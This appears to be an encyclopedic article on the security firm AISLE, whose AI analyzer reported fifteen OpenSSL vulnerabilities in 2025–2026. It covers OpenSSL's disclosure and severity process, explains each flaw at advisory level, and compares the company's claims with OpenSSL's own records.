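# AISLE's AI vulnerability analyzer and its record in OpenSSL, 2025 to 2026

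## OpenSSL, its security process and the company AISLE

AISLE is a security company with offices in San Francisco and Prague. Its AI system, the analyzer, searches source code for security flaws, checks what it finds and drafts repairs. In August 2025 the company's researchers began reporting flaws to the maintainers of OpenSSL, an open-source library that supplies encryption, digital signatures and certificate handling to much of the world's software. OpenSSL credited them with reporting all three vulnerabilities it fixed in September 2025 and all twelve it fixed in January 2026. Cohere, a Canadian developer of AI models, bought the company in November 2026.

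### What the library does

Most developers use a shared library for cryptography instead of writing their own code, and OpenSSL is among the most common choices. In its announcement of the January fixes, AISLE (2026) said that OpenSSL is downloaded more than 15 million times a year and reaches over 95% of IT organisations. Download counts are a poor measure of use, though, because many copies come bundled with an operating system or another product.

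OpenSSL is best known for securing connections with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. The client and server agree on encryption keys, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and they encrypt everything they send after that. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. Since version 3.2, OpenSSL has also supported QUIC, a newer protocol that combines data transport with the security of TLS.

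OpenSSL also protects messages and files that travel without a live connection. CMS (Cryptographic Message Syntax) is a format for signed or encrypted messages, and the secure email standard S/MIME uses it. CMS grew out of an older format, PKCS#7, for which OpenSSL still has separate functions. A PKCS#12 file holds a private key and its certificate, usually protected by a password. An administrator might use one to move a server's identity to another machine.

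Certificates, CMS messages and PKCS#12 files share one encoding, ASN.1 (Abstract Syntax Notation One), which stores data as nested items, each with a type label, a length and then the content. A program has to read the types and lengths from the file itself, so an attacker who writes the file chooses them. Code that uses them unchecked may read or write memory it should not touch. Several of the January 2026 vulnerabilities result from a missing check of this kind.

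A missing check matters more when the data can come from someone untrusted. A TLS server accepts data from anyone who connects. A PKCS#12 file normally comes from its owner, and Tomas Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, gave that as a reason for rating flaws in PKCS#12 handling as less severe than their technical consequences alone would suggest.

### Maintainers and release branches

Two organisations run the project as equals under OpenSSL's bylaws. The OpenSSL Software Foundation mainly serves non-commercial users, while OpenSSL Software Services, which the bylaws call the Corporation, mainly serves commercial ones. Committers, who have permission to change the main code, do the day-to-day work. To keep that permission, a committer must have written or reviewed at least ten accepted changes in the previous two calendar quarters.

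The project was once less well organised. *Using Conway's Law for good* (jlericson, 2025) recounts that until 2014 it ran on a tiny budget, goodwill and some consulting work. After the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory, the Linux Foundation funded two full-time OpenSSL developers for three years. Since 2020, the project's main income has come from support contracts with companies.

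Those customers pay partly for repairs to old versions. OpenSSL's *Release Strategy* (2014, last revised in May 2026) schedules a new version every April and October. Each version then becomes a branch, which gets patch releases with repairs but no new features. Version 3.5.4, for instance, is the fourth patch release of branch 3.5. An ordinary branch now gets 13 months of support, and one designated for long-term support gets at least five years, so OpenSSL always supports several branches at once.

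Users stay on old branches because a new major version can break programs written for the old one, and even a minor version adds features that a cautious vendor will want to test first. An operating system vendor, with thousands of programs that depend on one copy of the library, may therefore stay on one branch for years. A patch release lets the vendor fix a security hole without changing anything else.

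A flaw in old code usually exists in every branch that inherited it, which multiplies the maintainers' work. Mraz (2025) listed fixed versions in seven branches for one of the September 2025 vulnerabilities in *OpenSSL Security Advisory*. The two oldest branches, 1.1.1 and 1.0.2, no longer have public support, and only customers with premium contracts could get their fixes.

### Why a new vulnerability seemed rare

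In early November 2025, OpenSSL's vulnerability index listed four vulnerabilities numbered for 2025, compared with nine for 2024, 18 for 2023 and 15 for 2022. These are small numbers for a library of this age and exposure. Serious flaws were even rarer. In January 2026, OpenSSL published a vulnerability that might let an attacker run code on a remote machine, and gave it the second-highest of its four severity ratings. Datadog Security Labs' *OpenSSL January 2026 Security Update* (2026) describes it as the first vulnerability of that kind to get this rating since one numbered in 2022.

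Many people and tools had already checked OpenSSL's code by then. Committers review each other's changes. The release rules require every warning from Coverity, a commercial program that scans source code for likely errors, to be resolved or marked as false or ignorable before a new version ships. OpenSSL has also had outside audits, including Trail of Bits' *OpenSSL Security Assessment* (2024), which combined manual review with automated testing. Trail of Bits warned that its time was limited and that its findings should not be treated as a complete list of the library's flaws.

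However, a low count of new vulnerabilities could equally mean that a library has few flaws left or that the people searching lacked the ability or patience to find the rest. Events in 2026 favour the second explanation. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5*, the index for a single branch, has eight new entries from two days, 10 and 17 November 2026. All eight carry the lowest rating. Some concern fairly new code such as QUIC, but two affect versions as far back as the 1.0.2 branch, so earlier searches had missed them for years. New OpenSSL vulnerabilities were therefore rare in 2025, when AISLE began, but were no longer rare a year later.

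### From private report to public advisory

Anyone who finds a flaw in OpenSSL can report it by email to a private address. Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, reporters send a separate email for each issue, and a Security Response Team reads them. The team consists of people from the OpenSSL Foundation and the OpenSSL Corporation, and committers who have chosen to take part. It may consult outsiders in confidence when they can help investigate a flaw or test a fix.

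The team must establish whether the reported behaviour is real, and then whether it counts as a security issue. For the second decision it uses a threat model, which lists attacks that OpenSSL does not promise to protect against. These include attacks by someone who can measure a device's power consumption or tamper with its hardware, flaws in the processor, and attacks that only crash OpenSSL's command-line tool. The threat model also excludes cases in which an application passes hostile data to a function that was never meant to receive it. The maintainers may still fix such problems, but they do not assign them CVE numbers.

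Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is an industry-wide scheme that gives each publicly known vulnerability its own identifier. The year in the identifier is the year the number was reserved. CVE-2025-15467, for example, became public only in January 2026. In OpenSSL, a flaw counts as a vulnerability rather than an ordinary bug when the maintainers have accepted that it has security consequences and have published it under a CVE number.

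That decision is a matter of judgement, and people dispute it. In 2026 the Okta Red Team, a group that tests security by attacking systems, reported a way to exhaust an OpenSSL server's resources and named it "HollowByte". Press articles questioned how the maintainers had assessed the report and handled the fix. OpenSSL replied in a blog post that the behaviour was real and that it had changed the library in response. It also said that the report had combined two quite different things under one headline.

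#### The four severity levels

Once the team has accepted a flaw, it rates the risk based on which versions the flaw affects, how people commonly configure and use the library, and its experience with past cases. The definitions use two terms. Denial of service means an attacker can crash a program or tie it up so that it stops serving its users. Remote code execution means an attacker can run instructions of their choosing on somebody else's machine, which is usually the worst outcome of a software flaw.

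| Severity | What belongs there | What OpenSSL does, under the policy as of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Flaws in common configurations that attackers are likely to be able to exploit: large leaks of server memory, easy remote theft of a server's private keys, probable remote code execution | Works in private and releases new versions of all supported branches as soon as possible |
| High | Flaws with a lower risk than Critical, perhaps because they affect rarer configurations or only the client side, or because they are harder to exploit | Works in private, for no more than a month where it controls the timing, then releases new versions of all supported branches |
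| Moderate | Flaws that cause only denial of service, flaws in less common protocols, and local flaws | Generally keeps the matter private until the next scheduled patch release |
| Low | Flaws confined to the command-line tool, denial of service in less common protocols or only on the client side, and attacks that need several unlikely conditions at once | Repairs the flaw in public and includes the repair in the next scheduled patch release |

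The scale began with three levels. OpenSSL added a fourth, "Critical", in 2015 because "High" covered a wide range of problems, from denial of service upwards (OpenSSL, *New severity level, "Critical"*, 2015). Users who knew only that a High fix was coming could not tell how urgent it was. The maintainers assign their own ratings instead of using CVSS, a score from 0 to 10 that other bodies compute for the same vulnerabilities, because they think it takes too little account of how likely a vulnerable configuration is.

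The wording in the table is also newer than the ratings of AISLE's fifteen vulnerabilities. On 17 June 2026, Mraz (2026) recorded adjustments to the severity levels and a clarification of the threat model in *Address some of the issues with the security policy*. Ratings from September 2025 and January 2026 may therefore not match today's definitions exactly.

The treatment of Low issues changed more visibly. In March 2026 OpenSSL (2026) announced a Low issue and pointed users to the fix in the public code, without making a new release before the next one was due. The June revision treated Low issues like Moderate ones by default, and OpenSSL's *Security Policy* still had that rule in July. By October the maintainers were again fixing Low issues in public, now with a summary for each week that has any. A steady flow of minor reports would explain the change, but the policy gives no reason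 for it.

#### Secrecy until the fix is ready

OpenSSL's code and every change to it are public, so a fix that appears there before users can install it shows attackers where to look. Projects usually address this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and nobody publishes it until a fix is ready. In a discussion shortly before the September 2025 releases, a user suggested that the coming security fixes were already visible in the public code. Mraz (2025), in *New OpenSSL Releases*, replied that they were not, because the maintainers add fixes for anything above Low severity only immediately before a release. Mraz added that the user's colleague had most likely spotted the fix for a bug that OpenSSL did not class as a security issue.

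OpenSSL's maintainers send details and patches to operating system makers and certain other projects and customers about two weeks before a release that fixes any flaw rated above Low severity, so they can prepare their own updates. About a week before the release, the maintainers tell the public only its date and the severity of the flaws it fixes.

Stanislav Fort, one of AISLE's founders, reported CVE-2025-15467 on 14 December 2025. It is the only one of AISLE's fifteen findings that OpenSSL rated High. Igor Ustinov developed the fix, and OpenSSL published the vulnerability and the fix on 27 January 2026, 44 days after the report and longer than the policy's target of a month. On 10 February, Jan Lübbe, of the company Pengutronix, reported that the same flaw affected a second kind of CMS message. OpenSSL (2026) added this to the entry with Lübbe's name and the date.

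#### What an advisory contains

An advisory is OpenSSL's official notice of the vulnerabilities it has fixed. Each entry has a title, a CVE number, a severity rating and a short description of the flaw and its possible harm, followed by a longer explanation that often includes the reason for the rating. The entry lists the affected branches and the version users of each should upgrade to. It also indicates whether the flaw affects the FIPS module, the part of the library built to meet a US government standard for cryptography. It ends with the name and employer of the person who reported the flaw, the date of the report, and the name of the developer who fixed it. If someone else independently reported the same flaw, the entry usually includes that person's name and report date too.

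These closing lines make the advisories good evidence of who reported a flaw to OpenSSL and when, since OpenSSL has no stake in AISLE's reputation. But the advisories don't record how the flaw was found, so a reader cannot learn from them how long the search took, how many false alarms came before the real find, or how much of the work a person did.

The credits in the September 2025 and January 2026 advisories name only people, with "Aisle Research" in brackets as the employer. This was customary, but in June 2026 OpenSSL (2026) also named an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, when it credited a High vulnerability to Thai Duong of Calif.io "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". The statement that an AI system found AISLE's fifteen vulnerabilities comes from the company. In its January announcement, Fort said that AI discovered all twelve of that month's vulnerabilities and that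 the research team validated them. Mraz, whom the same announcement quotes as the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, confirmed that AISLE had reported all twelve and praised the quality of the reports, but did not comment on how the company had found the flaws.

### AISLE, from its founding to its sale

Three people founded AISLE. Ondrej Vlcek, its chief executive, spent more than two decades at the Czech antivirus maker Avast and, according to The Next Web, rose there from intern to chief executive. After Avast merged with NortonLifeLock, he became president of the combined company, Gen Digital. Jaya Baloo, the chief operating officer, had led security at the telecommunications company KPN, at Avast and at the security firm Rapid7. Stanislav Fort, the chief scientist, came from AI research and had worked at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Stability AI.

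Evertiq's *Cohere to acquire AISLE to advance cyber-resilient sovereign AI* (2026) dates AISLE's founding to 2024, while the Canadian Press, in BNN Bloomberg's *AI firm Cohere to buy cybersecurity company Aisle* (2026), dates it to 2025. The gap may only reflect the time between starting work and registering the company. Fort's first three reports that led to published vulnerabilities reached the OpenSSL maintainers on 9, 16 and 18 August 2025, and the project published the fixes on 30 September.

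AISLE had not yet introduced itself to the public at that point. It did so on 16 October 2025, announcing a system that "autonomously identifies, triages and remediates" software flaws, with people reviewing and approving each repair before use (AISLE, 2025). Its investors included Jeff Dean, chief scientist at Google, and Thomas Wolf, chief scientist at the AI company Hugging Face. The product was for large organisations with long backlogs of unrepaired flaws. Such customers rarely let outsiders examine their code or security records, so work on a public library, whose advisories anyone can read, let AISLE demonstrate its system in a way that its private contracts could not.

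The industry uses the term "zero-day" loosely, and AISLE's launch announcement uses it in two senses. In the stricter sense, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about, and may already be exploiting, before the software's makers learn of it, which leaves the makers zero days to prepare. AISLE mostly uses the term for any flaw that the maintainers did not know about when they received the report. The announcement offers to repair "zero-day" flaws, but it also offers to deal with vulnerabilities before they "become zero-days" in attackers' hands, which is the stricter sense. When AISLE counts its OpenSSL findings as zero-days, it is using the looser sense, which does not imply that anyone had exploited the flaws.

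In 2026 AISLE added Snapshot, a product that customers can run on their own machines. The Next Web described it as meeting demand from organisations, many of them European, that wanted something comparable to Anthropic's Mythos model but didn't have access to it. Mythos is highly capable of finding software flaws, and Anthropic had limited it to a small group of companies. Snapshot brought AISLE close to the business of Cohere, a Toronto company that sells what it calls sovereign AI, systems that governments and companies can keep under their own control.

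On 15 October 2026 Cohere announced that it proposed to buy AISLE. The two companies had signed only a letter of intent, and Cohere did not disclose the price or a closing date. On 13 November it completed its purchases of AISLE and Cubic, a start-up whose software reviews code, again without disclosing the terms. BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026) put AISLE's team at 50 people, who joined Cohere's workforce of more than 800.

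All three founders took senior posts at Cohere. Vlcek became senior vice president in charge of Cohere Cyber, a new cybersecurity business, and Baloo became chief information security officer for the whole company. Fort, who is named on most of the fifteen OpenSSL reports, became vice president for AI security, a post that combines security research with work on training Cohere's own models. When it announced the deal, Cohere said it was combining the two because security problems are hard and their answers can be checked, which makes them useful for testing and improving future models. Cohere also plans to make Prague, where AISLE already had an office, its global centre for AI cybersecurity, and has promised a substantial long-term investment there.

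## The three vulnerabilities fixed in September 2025

The three vulnerabilities that OpenSSL fixed on 30 September 2025 are all in code that most programs never run. CVE-2025-9230, in the decryption of password-protected messages, and CVE-2025-9232, in a small HTTP client inside the library, are mistakes in handling memory. CVE-2025-9231, in a Chinese signature algorithm on 64-bit ARM processors, is a timing leak, which takes quite different work to find and confirm.

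### CVE-2025-9230: a wrong length check

CMS, the format for signed or encrypted messages, lets a sender protect a message with a password. The sender's software encrypts the content with a random key, then encrypts, or "wraps", that key with a second key derived from the password. Under RFC 3211, the internet standard for this wrapping, the software puts the random key's length and a few check bytes in front of the key before wrapping it. The recipient's software unwraps the data, uses the check bytes to test whether the password was right, and copies out the stated number of bytes.

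OpenSSL's code checked the stated length against the size of the package incorrectly, so some lengths that were too large passed. The copying then ran past the end of the memory set aside for it. In its advisory, OpenSSL (2025) warned that reading out of bounds could crash the program, and that writing out of bounds could corrupt memory, which could cause anything from a crash to the execution of an attacker's code.

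An attacker would need an application that decrypts password-protected CMS messages from strangers. OpenSSL thought a successful attack unlikely even then and said very few people use this kind of encryption, so it rated the flaw Moderate, although the consequences could be severe. The Linux distributor Red Hat also rated it Moderate, but its *CVE-2025-9230* gives much the same reasons, so its agreement adds little independent evidence.

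Fort reported this flaw, by far the oldest of the three, on 9 August 2025. AISLE's own account, *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (Fort, 2025), published on 29 October, dates the error to late 2009. OpenSSL gives no date, but it lists every branch it was still repairing as affected, back to 1.0.2. Fort says the flaw survived so long because programs seldom run this code. That is plausible, and other researchers reported another flaw in the same function in 2026.

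### CVE-2025-9232: a missing terminator

OpenSSL's HTTP client mostly serves two certificate protocols. OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) lets a program check whether a certificate is still valid, and CMP (Certificate Management Protocol) lets it request and renew certificates. Many organisations send this traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server. An administrator can list hosts that should bypass the proxy in a setting called "no_proxy", and the client compares the host in each web address with that list.

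OpenSSL is written in C, where a zero byte marks the end of a piece of text. When the host was an IPv6 address, the newer kind of numeric internet address, OpenSSL copied it without adding the zero byte. The comparison could then continue past the end of the address into whatever was next in memory.

At worst, the flaw causes a crash. To trigger it, an attacker would have to make an application fetch a web address the attacker chose, on a machine where "no_proxy" is set. OpenSSL considered it unlikely that an attacker could control the addresses used for OCSP and CMP, and rated the flaw Low. OpenSSL says Fort reported it on 16 August.

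Fort dates this error to mid-2024, about a year before the report. According to OpenSSL, the faulty code arrived with versions 3.4.0 and 3.5.0 and with four patch releases for older branches: 3.0.16, 3.1.8, 3.2.4 and 3.3.3. Those patch releases also fixed a timing leak that OpenSSL had announced in January 2025, so users who stayed on an older branch and installed its security updates got a new flaw along with the fix. Branch 3.1 never received a repair because its support had ended by September.

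### CVE-2025-9231: a timing leak in SM2 signatures

SM2 is a Chinese national standard for public-key cryptography. A signer has a permanent private key *d* and picks a fresh secret number *k*, the nonce, for each signature. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

s = (1 + d)⁻¹ (k − rd) mod n

where *n* is a public constant and "mod *n*" means that only the remainder after division by *n* counts. Anyone who sees the signature knows *r*, *s* and *n*, so the only unknowns are *d* and *k*. Someone who learned *k* for a single signature could work out the private key and sign in its owner's name.

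OpenSSL explains in its entries on later SM2 leaks that even partial information about the nonces, collected from many signatures, can reveal the private key. BoringSSL's *OpenSSL Advisory* (2025), from the Google team that maintains its own variant of OpenSSL, gives a similar warning about ECDSA, a more widely used signature algorithm that also relies on a secret nonce.

The time a computer takes to sign can give such clues. If the calculation takes slightly longer for some nonces than for others, an observer with a precise clock learns something about each nonce. Cryptographic programmers guard against this with constant-time code, which does the same work whatever the secret values are. OpenSSL had a faster version of SM2 for 64-bit ARM processors, and Fort traced the leak to a step in it called modular inversion, the counterpart of division in this kind of arithmetic, which took longer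 for some numbers than for others. OpenSSL lists branches 3.2 and later as affected, and Fort says the leak was about two years old. OpenSSL dates the report to 18 August.

The flaw could expose private keys, but most servers never use SM2 to prove their identity because OpenSSL does not directly support certificates with SM2 keys in TLS. A user can add that support through a custom provider, a plug-in module with extra algorithms. OpenSSL rated the flaw Moderate because it thought an attacker might in that case recover the key by timing the server over a network. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9231* also rates the flaw Moderate and mentions that an attack needs high-precision timing and a specialised setup.

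Moderate is a high rating for a timing leak by OpenSSL's usual standards. Mraz (2025), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [20th January 2025]* described a leak in ECDSA that changed the signing time by about 300 nanoseconds for certain nonces. Mraz rated it Low because an attacker would need to be on the same computer or have a very fast connection to it. In September 2026 OpenSSL published three more timing leaks that affect SM2 signatures, and rated all of them Low. It described one as very small but gave no reason for the lower rating of the other two. OpenSSL had revised its severity levels and threat model in June 2026, which may partly explain the lower ratings.

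### Why a timing leak is harder to establish

The wrong length check and the missing terminator are visible in the source code. A reader can show that the program will go out of bounds on any machine by comparing how much memory it has set aside with how much it may try to read or write. Automated memory checkers can also catch such errors by stopping a test program when it touches memory it should not, but only if a test reaches the faulty line under the right conditions. That is less likely in code that few people use.

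The SM2 code, by contrast, calculated correct signatures, so it would have passed an ordinary test that compares a program's output with the expected answer. The fault was in how long the calculation took, which depends on the compiler and the processor as well as the source code. A developer who tested OpenSSL only on an Intel machine would never have run the affected code.

Reading the source can uncover an inversion routine whose number of steps varies with its input, which is a reason for concern in code that handles secrets. Someone then has to time many signatures on the actual hardware and test whether the times depend on the secret, because reading alone cannot show that the variation is large enough to measure or that it reveals anything useful about the nonce. Fort's report therefore needed measurements to support it.

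Repairs to timing leaks are also harder to judge, because making one operation constant-time doesn't protect the operations around it, whereas correcting a length check removes that error completely. CVE-2026-54875, one of the leaks that OpenSSL published in September 2026, is in the same optimised SM2 code. It comes from scalar multiplication, another step in signing, which the 2025 fix did not change. Abhinav Agarwal reported it on 2 May 2026, and Feng Xue reported it independently on 6 June.

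Timing leaks can also survive in widely used code. BoringSSL's developers removed the ECDSA leak from their library in November 2017, more than seven years before OpenSSL announced its fix.

### Where AISLE's account and the advisory differ

Fort's account of 29 October agrees with OpenSSL's advisory on the severity of each flaw and broadly on its causes and effects, but less well on the dates. Fort wrote that AISLE's system identified all three flaws between 9 and 16 August and that the company reported them within hours. OpenSSL dates the last report, on the SM2 leak, to 18 August. If both sets of dates are right, AISLE took roughly a day or more to report that leak after finding it.

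The 16th was a Saturday, but OpenSSL dated the other two reports to Saturdays, so a weekend delay at its end is unlikely to explain the gap. AISLE may have spent the extra time measuring the leak, or Fort may have given the dates loosely. The gap has little bearing on AISLE's credit for the reports, since OpenSSL credits nobody else with reporting any of the three.

Fort next gives 20 August as the date the CVE numbers were assigned, which matches the official records. According to CVE (2025), the programme that runs the numbering scheme, OpenSSL reserved CVE-2025-9230 that morning and CVE-2025-9231 two seconds later (CVE, 2025). The maintainers thus took the SM2 leak seriously enough to reserve a number for it within two days of receiving the report.

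A more important difference is in how Fort and OpenSSL described remote attacks on SM2. Fort wrote that AISLE's report included a proof of concept "demonstrating a potential for remote exploitability". OpenSSL wrote that the reporter had not tried to recover a key over a network, but that measurements had revealed a timing signal that might allow it. The two statements are compatible, but a reader could easily take Fort's to mean that AISLE had carried out a remote attack.

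Such an attack requires a signing time that depends on the secret, a timing difference that remains measurable despite random network delays, and enough signatures to calculate the key. OpenSSL confirms only that there was a timing signal. Later in the same account, Fort writes more cautiously that the leak "could theoretically enable private key recovery" in specialised settings. SecurityWeek's headline, *OpenSSL Vulnerabilities Allow Private Key Recovery, Code Execution, DoS Attacks* (2025), omits this qualification, although the article quotes OpenSSL's caveats.

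Fort also described the three flaws as a group in ways that fit the CMS flaw best. Fort stated that all three had escaped "years of expert review", but while the CMS flaw dated from 2009, one of the others was only about a year old. Fort also emphasized fixes across seven branches. OpenSSL's release announcement (2025) listed the CMS fix for all seven, the HTTP client fix for five and the SM2 fix for four.

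### "Three of the four OpenSSL vulnerabilities of 2025"

The title of Fort's account is a claim about AISLE's share of discoveries, and it is correct by the company's method of counting, which Fort explains. By late October, OpenSSL had published four vulnerabilities with CVE-2025 numbers, and AISLE had reported three of them.

The fourth is CVE-2025-4575, which OpenSSL (2025) published on 22 May. When an administrator used OpenSSL's command-line tool to mark a certificate as rejected for a particular purpose, a copy-and-paste error in version 3.5 caused the tool to mark it as trusted for that purpose instead. OpenSSL rated the flaw Low, as it usually does for flaws in that tool.

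Early in 2025, OpenSSL had also published two vulnerabilities with 2024 CVE numbers, the ECDSA timing leak and CVE-2024-12797. OpenSSL rated the second more serious than any of AISLE's three. Mraz (2025), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [11th February 2025]*, explained that it affects TLS clients that identify a server by a bare public key instead of a certificate. Such a client could fail to detect that the server had not proved its identity, which would let an attacker intercept the connection. The feature is off by default, and both client and server have to enable it.

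These are the six vulnerabilities that OpenSSL published between January and October 2025:

| Number | Reporter | Reported | Published | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-13176 (ECDSA timing) | George Pantelakis and Alicja Kario, Red Hat | 4 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | Low |
| CVE-2024-12797 (server identity) | Apple | 18 December 2024 | 11 February 2025 | High |
| CVE-2025-4575 (command-line tool) | Alexandr Sosedkin, Red Hat | 2 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | Low |
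| CVE-2025-9230 (CMS length check) | Stanislav Fort, AISLE | 9 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Moderate |
| CVE-2025-9232 (HTTP client) | Stanislav Fort, AISLE | 16 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Low |
| CVE-2025-9231 (SM2 timing) | Stanislav Fort, AISLE | 18 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Moderate |

AISLE reported three of the six OpenSSL vulnerabilities published in 2025. SecurityWeek also counted by publication date in its article on the September release, which mentions three other OpenSSL issues resolved that year, one of them rated High. A reader who saw only AISLE's title would probably assume that AISLE counted the same way, and would not guess that its total omits the most severe vulnerability of the period.

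However, publication dates are a poor guide to who was finding flaws in 2025, because Red Hat and Apple had reported theirs in 2024. AISLE again accounts for three of the four flaws reported during 2025 and published by October. The company's figure is therefore a reasonable measure of recent discoveries, even though the title does not include the basis for the count.

The year in a CVE number generally reflects when someone requested the number or disclosed the flaw, and is not meant to show when anyone discovered it (CVE, 2017). It is usually the year the number was reserved, but there are exceptions. CVE-2024-12797 was reserved on 19 December 2024, but OpenSSL reserved CVE-2024-13176 on 7 January 2025 (CVE, 2025). By reservation date, AISLE's share would be three of five.

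The totals are so small that adding or removing one vulnerability changes the share considerably. These counts all exclude a flaw in OpenSSL's OCSP code because it received no CVE number. Fort reported the flaw, and the maintainers fixed it before releasing the code. The title was also premature, because OpenSSL continued to issue 2025 CVE numbers after October. Most of the twelve vulnerabilities it published in January 2026 have 2025 numbers. AISLE reported all twelve, which raised its share of the 2025 numbers well above three quarters.

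## The twelve vulnerabilities fixed in January 2026

On 20 January 2026, Mraz announced that OpenSSL releases due in a week would fix a High-severity vulnerability. OpenSSL sent out the advisory at 16:20 Central European Time on 27 January, listing ten vulnerabilities. Twenty-nine minutes later, it sent a corrected version that added CVE-2026-22795 and CVE-2026-22796. The dates below are when AISLE first reported each flaw.

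| Number | Part of the library | Kind of flaw | Worst effect | Severity | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-11187 | PKCS#12 files, integrity check | Unchecked length and type | Crash, possibly code execution | Moderate | 11 September 2025 |
| CVE-2025-15467 | CMS messages | Unchecked length | Crash, possibly remote code execution | High | 14 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-15468 | QUIC | Null pointer | Crash | Low | 13 December 2025 |
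| CVE-2025-15469 | Command-line tool | Silent truncation | Part of a signed file left unprotected | Low | 13 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-66199 | TLS 1.3, compressed certificates | Size limit not applied | Exhausted memory | Low | 8 November 2025 |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Line-buffering filter | Out-of-bounds write | Memory corruption, usually a crash | Low | 1 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-69418 | OCB cipher mode | Last bytes skipped | Up to 15 bytes readable and open to tampering | Low | 16 December 2025 |
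| CVE-2025-69419 | PKCS#12 files, labels | Out-of-bounds write of one byte | Memory corruption | Low | 16 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Timestamps | Unchecked type | Crash | Low | 16 December 2025 |
| CVE-2025-69421 | PKCS#12 files, decryption | Null pointer | Crash | Low | 21 December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-22795 | PKCS#12 files, parsing | Unchecked type | Crash | Low | 8 January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-22796 | PKCS#7 signatures | Unchecked type | Crash | Low | 8 January 2026 |

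Four of these flaws can make OpenSSL write outside the memory it has set aside: CVE-2025-11187, CVE-2025-15467, CVE-2025-68160 and CVE-2025-69419. Five others can only crash a program, and one can make it use too much memory. The remaining two, CVE-2025-15469 and CVE-2025-69418, leave some data unprotected while OpenSSL appears to work normally, so a test that only looks for crashes would miss them.

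None of the twelve vulnerabilities affects the FIPS module. Only those rated Low affect the 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 branches, which some customers still pay to have supported.

### The High vulnerability: an unchecked length in CMS

CVE-2025-15467 is in the code that reads AuthEnvelopedData, a type of CMS message. The sender encrypts the message with a cipher that also authenticates it, usually AES-GCM. The cipher produces a short tag that depends on the key and the encrypted content. The recipient's software recalculates the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ, so nobody without the key should be able to forge or alter a message unnoticed.

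AES-GCM also needs an initialization vector (IV), a value that changes with each message so that the same text encrypts differently each time. The sender includes the IV, which is not secret, in the message with the cipher's other settings. The recipient's software has to read it before it can decrypt the message or check the tag.

OpenSSL copied the IV into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it would fit. If the IV was too long, the copy overwrote whatever came next. This memory was on the stack, where a program keeps the running function's temporary data and the address of the code to return to afterwards. An attacker who can overwrite that address may be able to make the program run different code. OpenSSL says that whether an attacker could do more than crash the program depends on the protections in the compiler and operating system.

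The flaw is serious mainly because OpenSSL makes the copy before it checks the tag, so an attacker can exploit it with a forged message and no valid key. CVE-2025-9230, the CMS flaw from September, affected only password-protected messages, which are rare, but the new flaw could affect software that opens encrypted email from strangers, because AuthEnvelopedData is part of S/MIME. TLS does not use CMS, so ordinary web traffic would not reach the faulty code.

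OpenSSL warned in its description about applications that read untrusted "CMS or PKCS#7 content", but the library has separate functions for the older PKCS#7 format. On a public security mailing list, Demi Marie Obenour asked whether a program that used the PKCS#7 functions to check a signature was affected. Mraz (2026), in *Re: OpenSSL Security Advisory*, answered that it was not, and that only the CMS functions had the flaw.

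### PKCS#12 files

Four of the twelve vulnerabilities are in the handling of PKCS#12 files. The most severe of them is CVE-2025-11187.

A PKCS#12 file usually contains a message authentication code (MAC), a check value that depends on the file's password. The recipient's software derives a key from the password, uses it to recalculate the MAC, and compares the result with the one in the file. PBMAC1 is a newer scheme for doing this, which OpenSSL has supported since version 3.4. Under PBMAC1, the file specifies the length of the derived key and supplies the salt, a value that the software mixes with the password so that two files with the same password get different keys.

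OpenSSL used both values without checking them. It had set aside a 64-byte buffer on the stack for the derived key, so a file that specified a longer key made OpenSSL write past the end of the buffer, and whoever wrote the file could choose how far. The salt should be a string of bytes, but if the file supplied another type of data, OpenSSL could try to read from an invalid address and crash.

OpenSSL rated this flaw Moderate because applications rarely accept these files, which hold private keys, from strangers. Obenour doubted this, since a customer of an online service may find it easier to upload a key and certificate together than to download a certificate request, sign it and upload the result. Obenour added that developers might accept untrusted files because they rely on the format's integrity check to reject bad ones. That check doesn't protect against this flaw, which is in the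 code that performs it.

Mraz replied that the practice was still uncommon enough for a Moderate rating. Neither offered figures. CVE-2025-11187 and CVE-2025-15467 are otherwise much alike. In both, OpenSSL uses a length from a file or message without checking it, overflows the stack and might run an attacker's code. The difference in rating therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how people use PKCS#12 files.

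The other three PKCS#12 flaws are rated Low. CVE-2025-69419 concerns the "friendly name", a readable label for a key or certificate. When converting the label to another text encoding, OpenSSL gave the conversion routine the wrong amount of available space for some characters. The routine then returned −1 to signal an error, but OpenSSL added this to the text's length as if it were a number of bytes. The length could become negative, and OpenSSL then wrote the text's terminating zero byte before the start of the memory it had set aside.

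Obenour pointed out that attackers had exploited one-byte errors before, and linked to an account of such an attack on Google's Chrome OS. Mraz replied that this flaw was much more constrained. An attacker can write only a single zero byte, and only in a program that uses one function to read the label. PKCS12_parse(), another function for reading these files, does not use the faulty code.

CVE-2025-69421 is simpler. A null pointer is a stored memory address that stands for "nothing here". A malformed file could leave OpenSSL's decryption code with a null pointer where it expected data. The code did not check for this, so the program would crash. OpenSSL says an attacker cannot use the flaw to do anything worse.

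### One mistake under three numbers

The last PKCS#12 flaw, CVE-2026-22795, is a type confusion, an error in which code treats one type of data as another. So are CVE-2026-22796, in PKCS#7 signatures, and CVE-2025-69420, in timestamps. Some fields in ASN.1, the encoding that all these formats share, may hold any type of data. BoringSSL (2026) explains that OpenSSL stores such a field in a structure with one space for the value, whatever its type, and a label for the type. Code has to read the label before it uses the value. If it handles a true-or-false value as text, for example, it may treat that value as a memory address and try to read from there.

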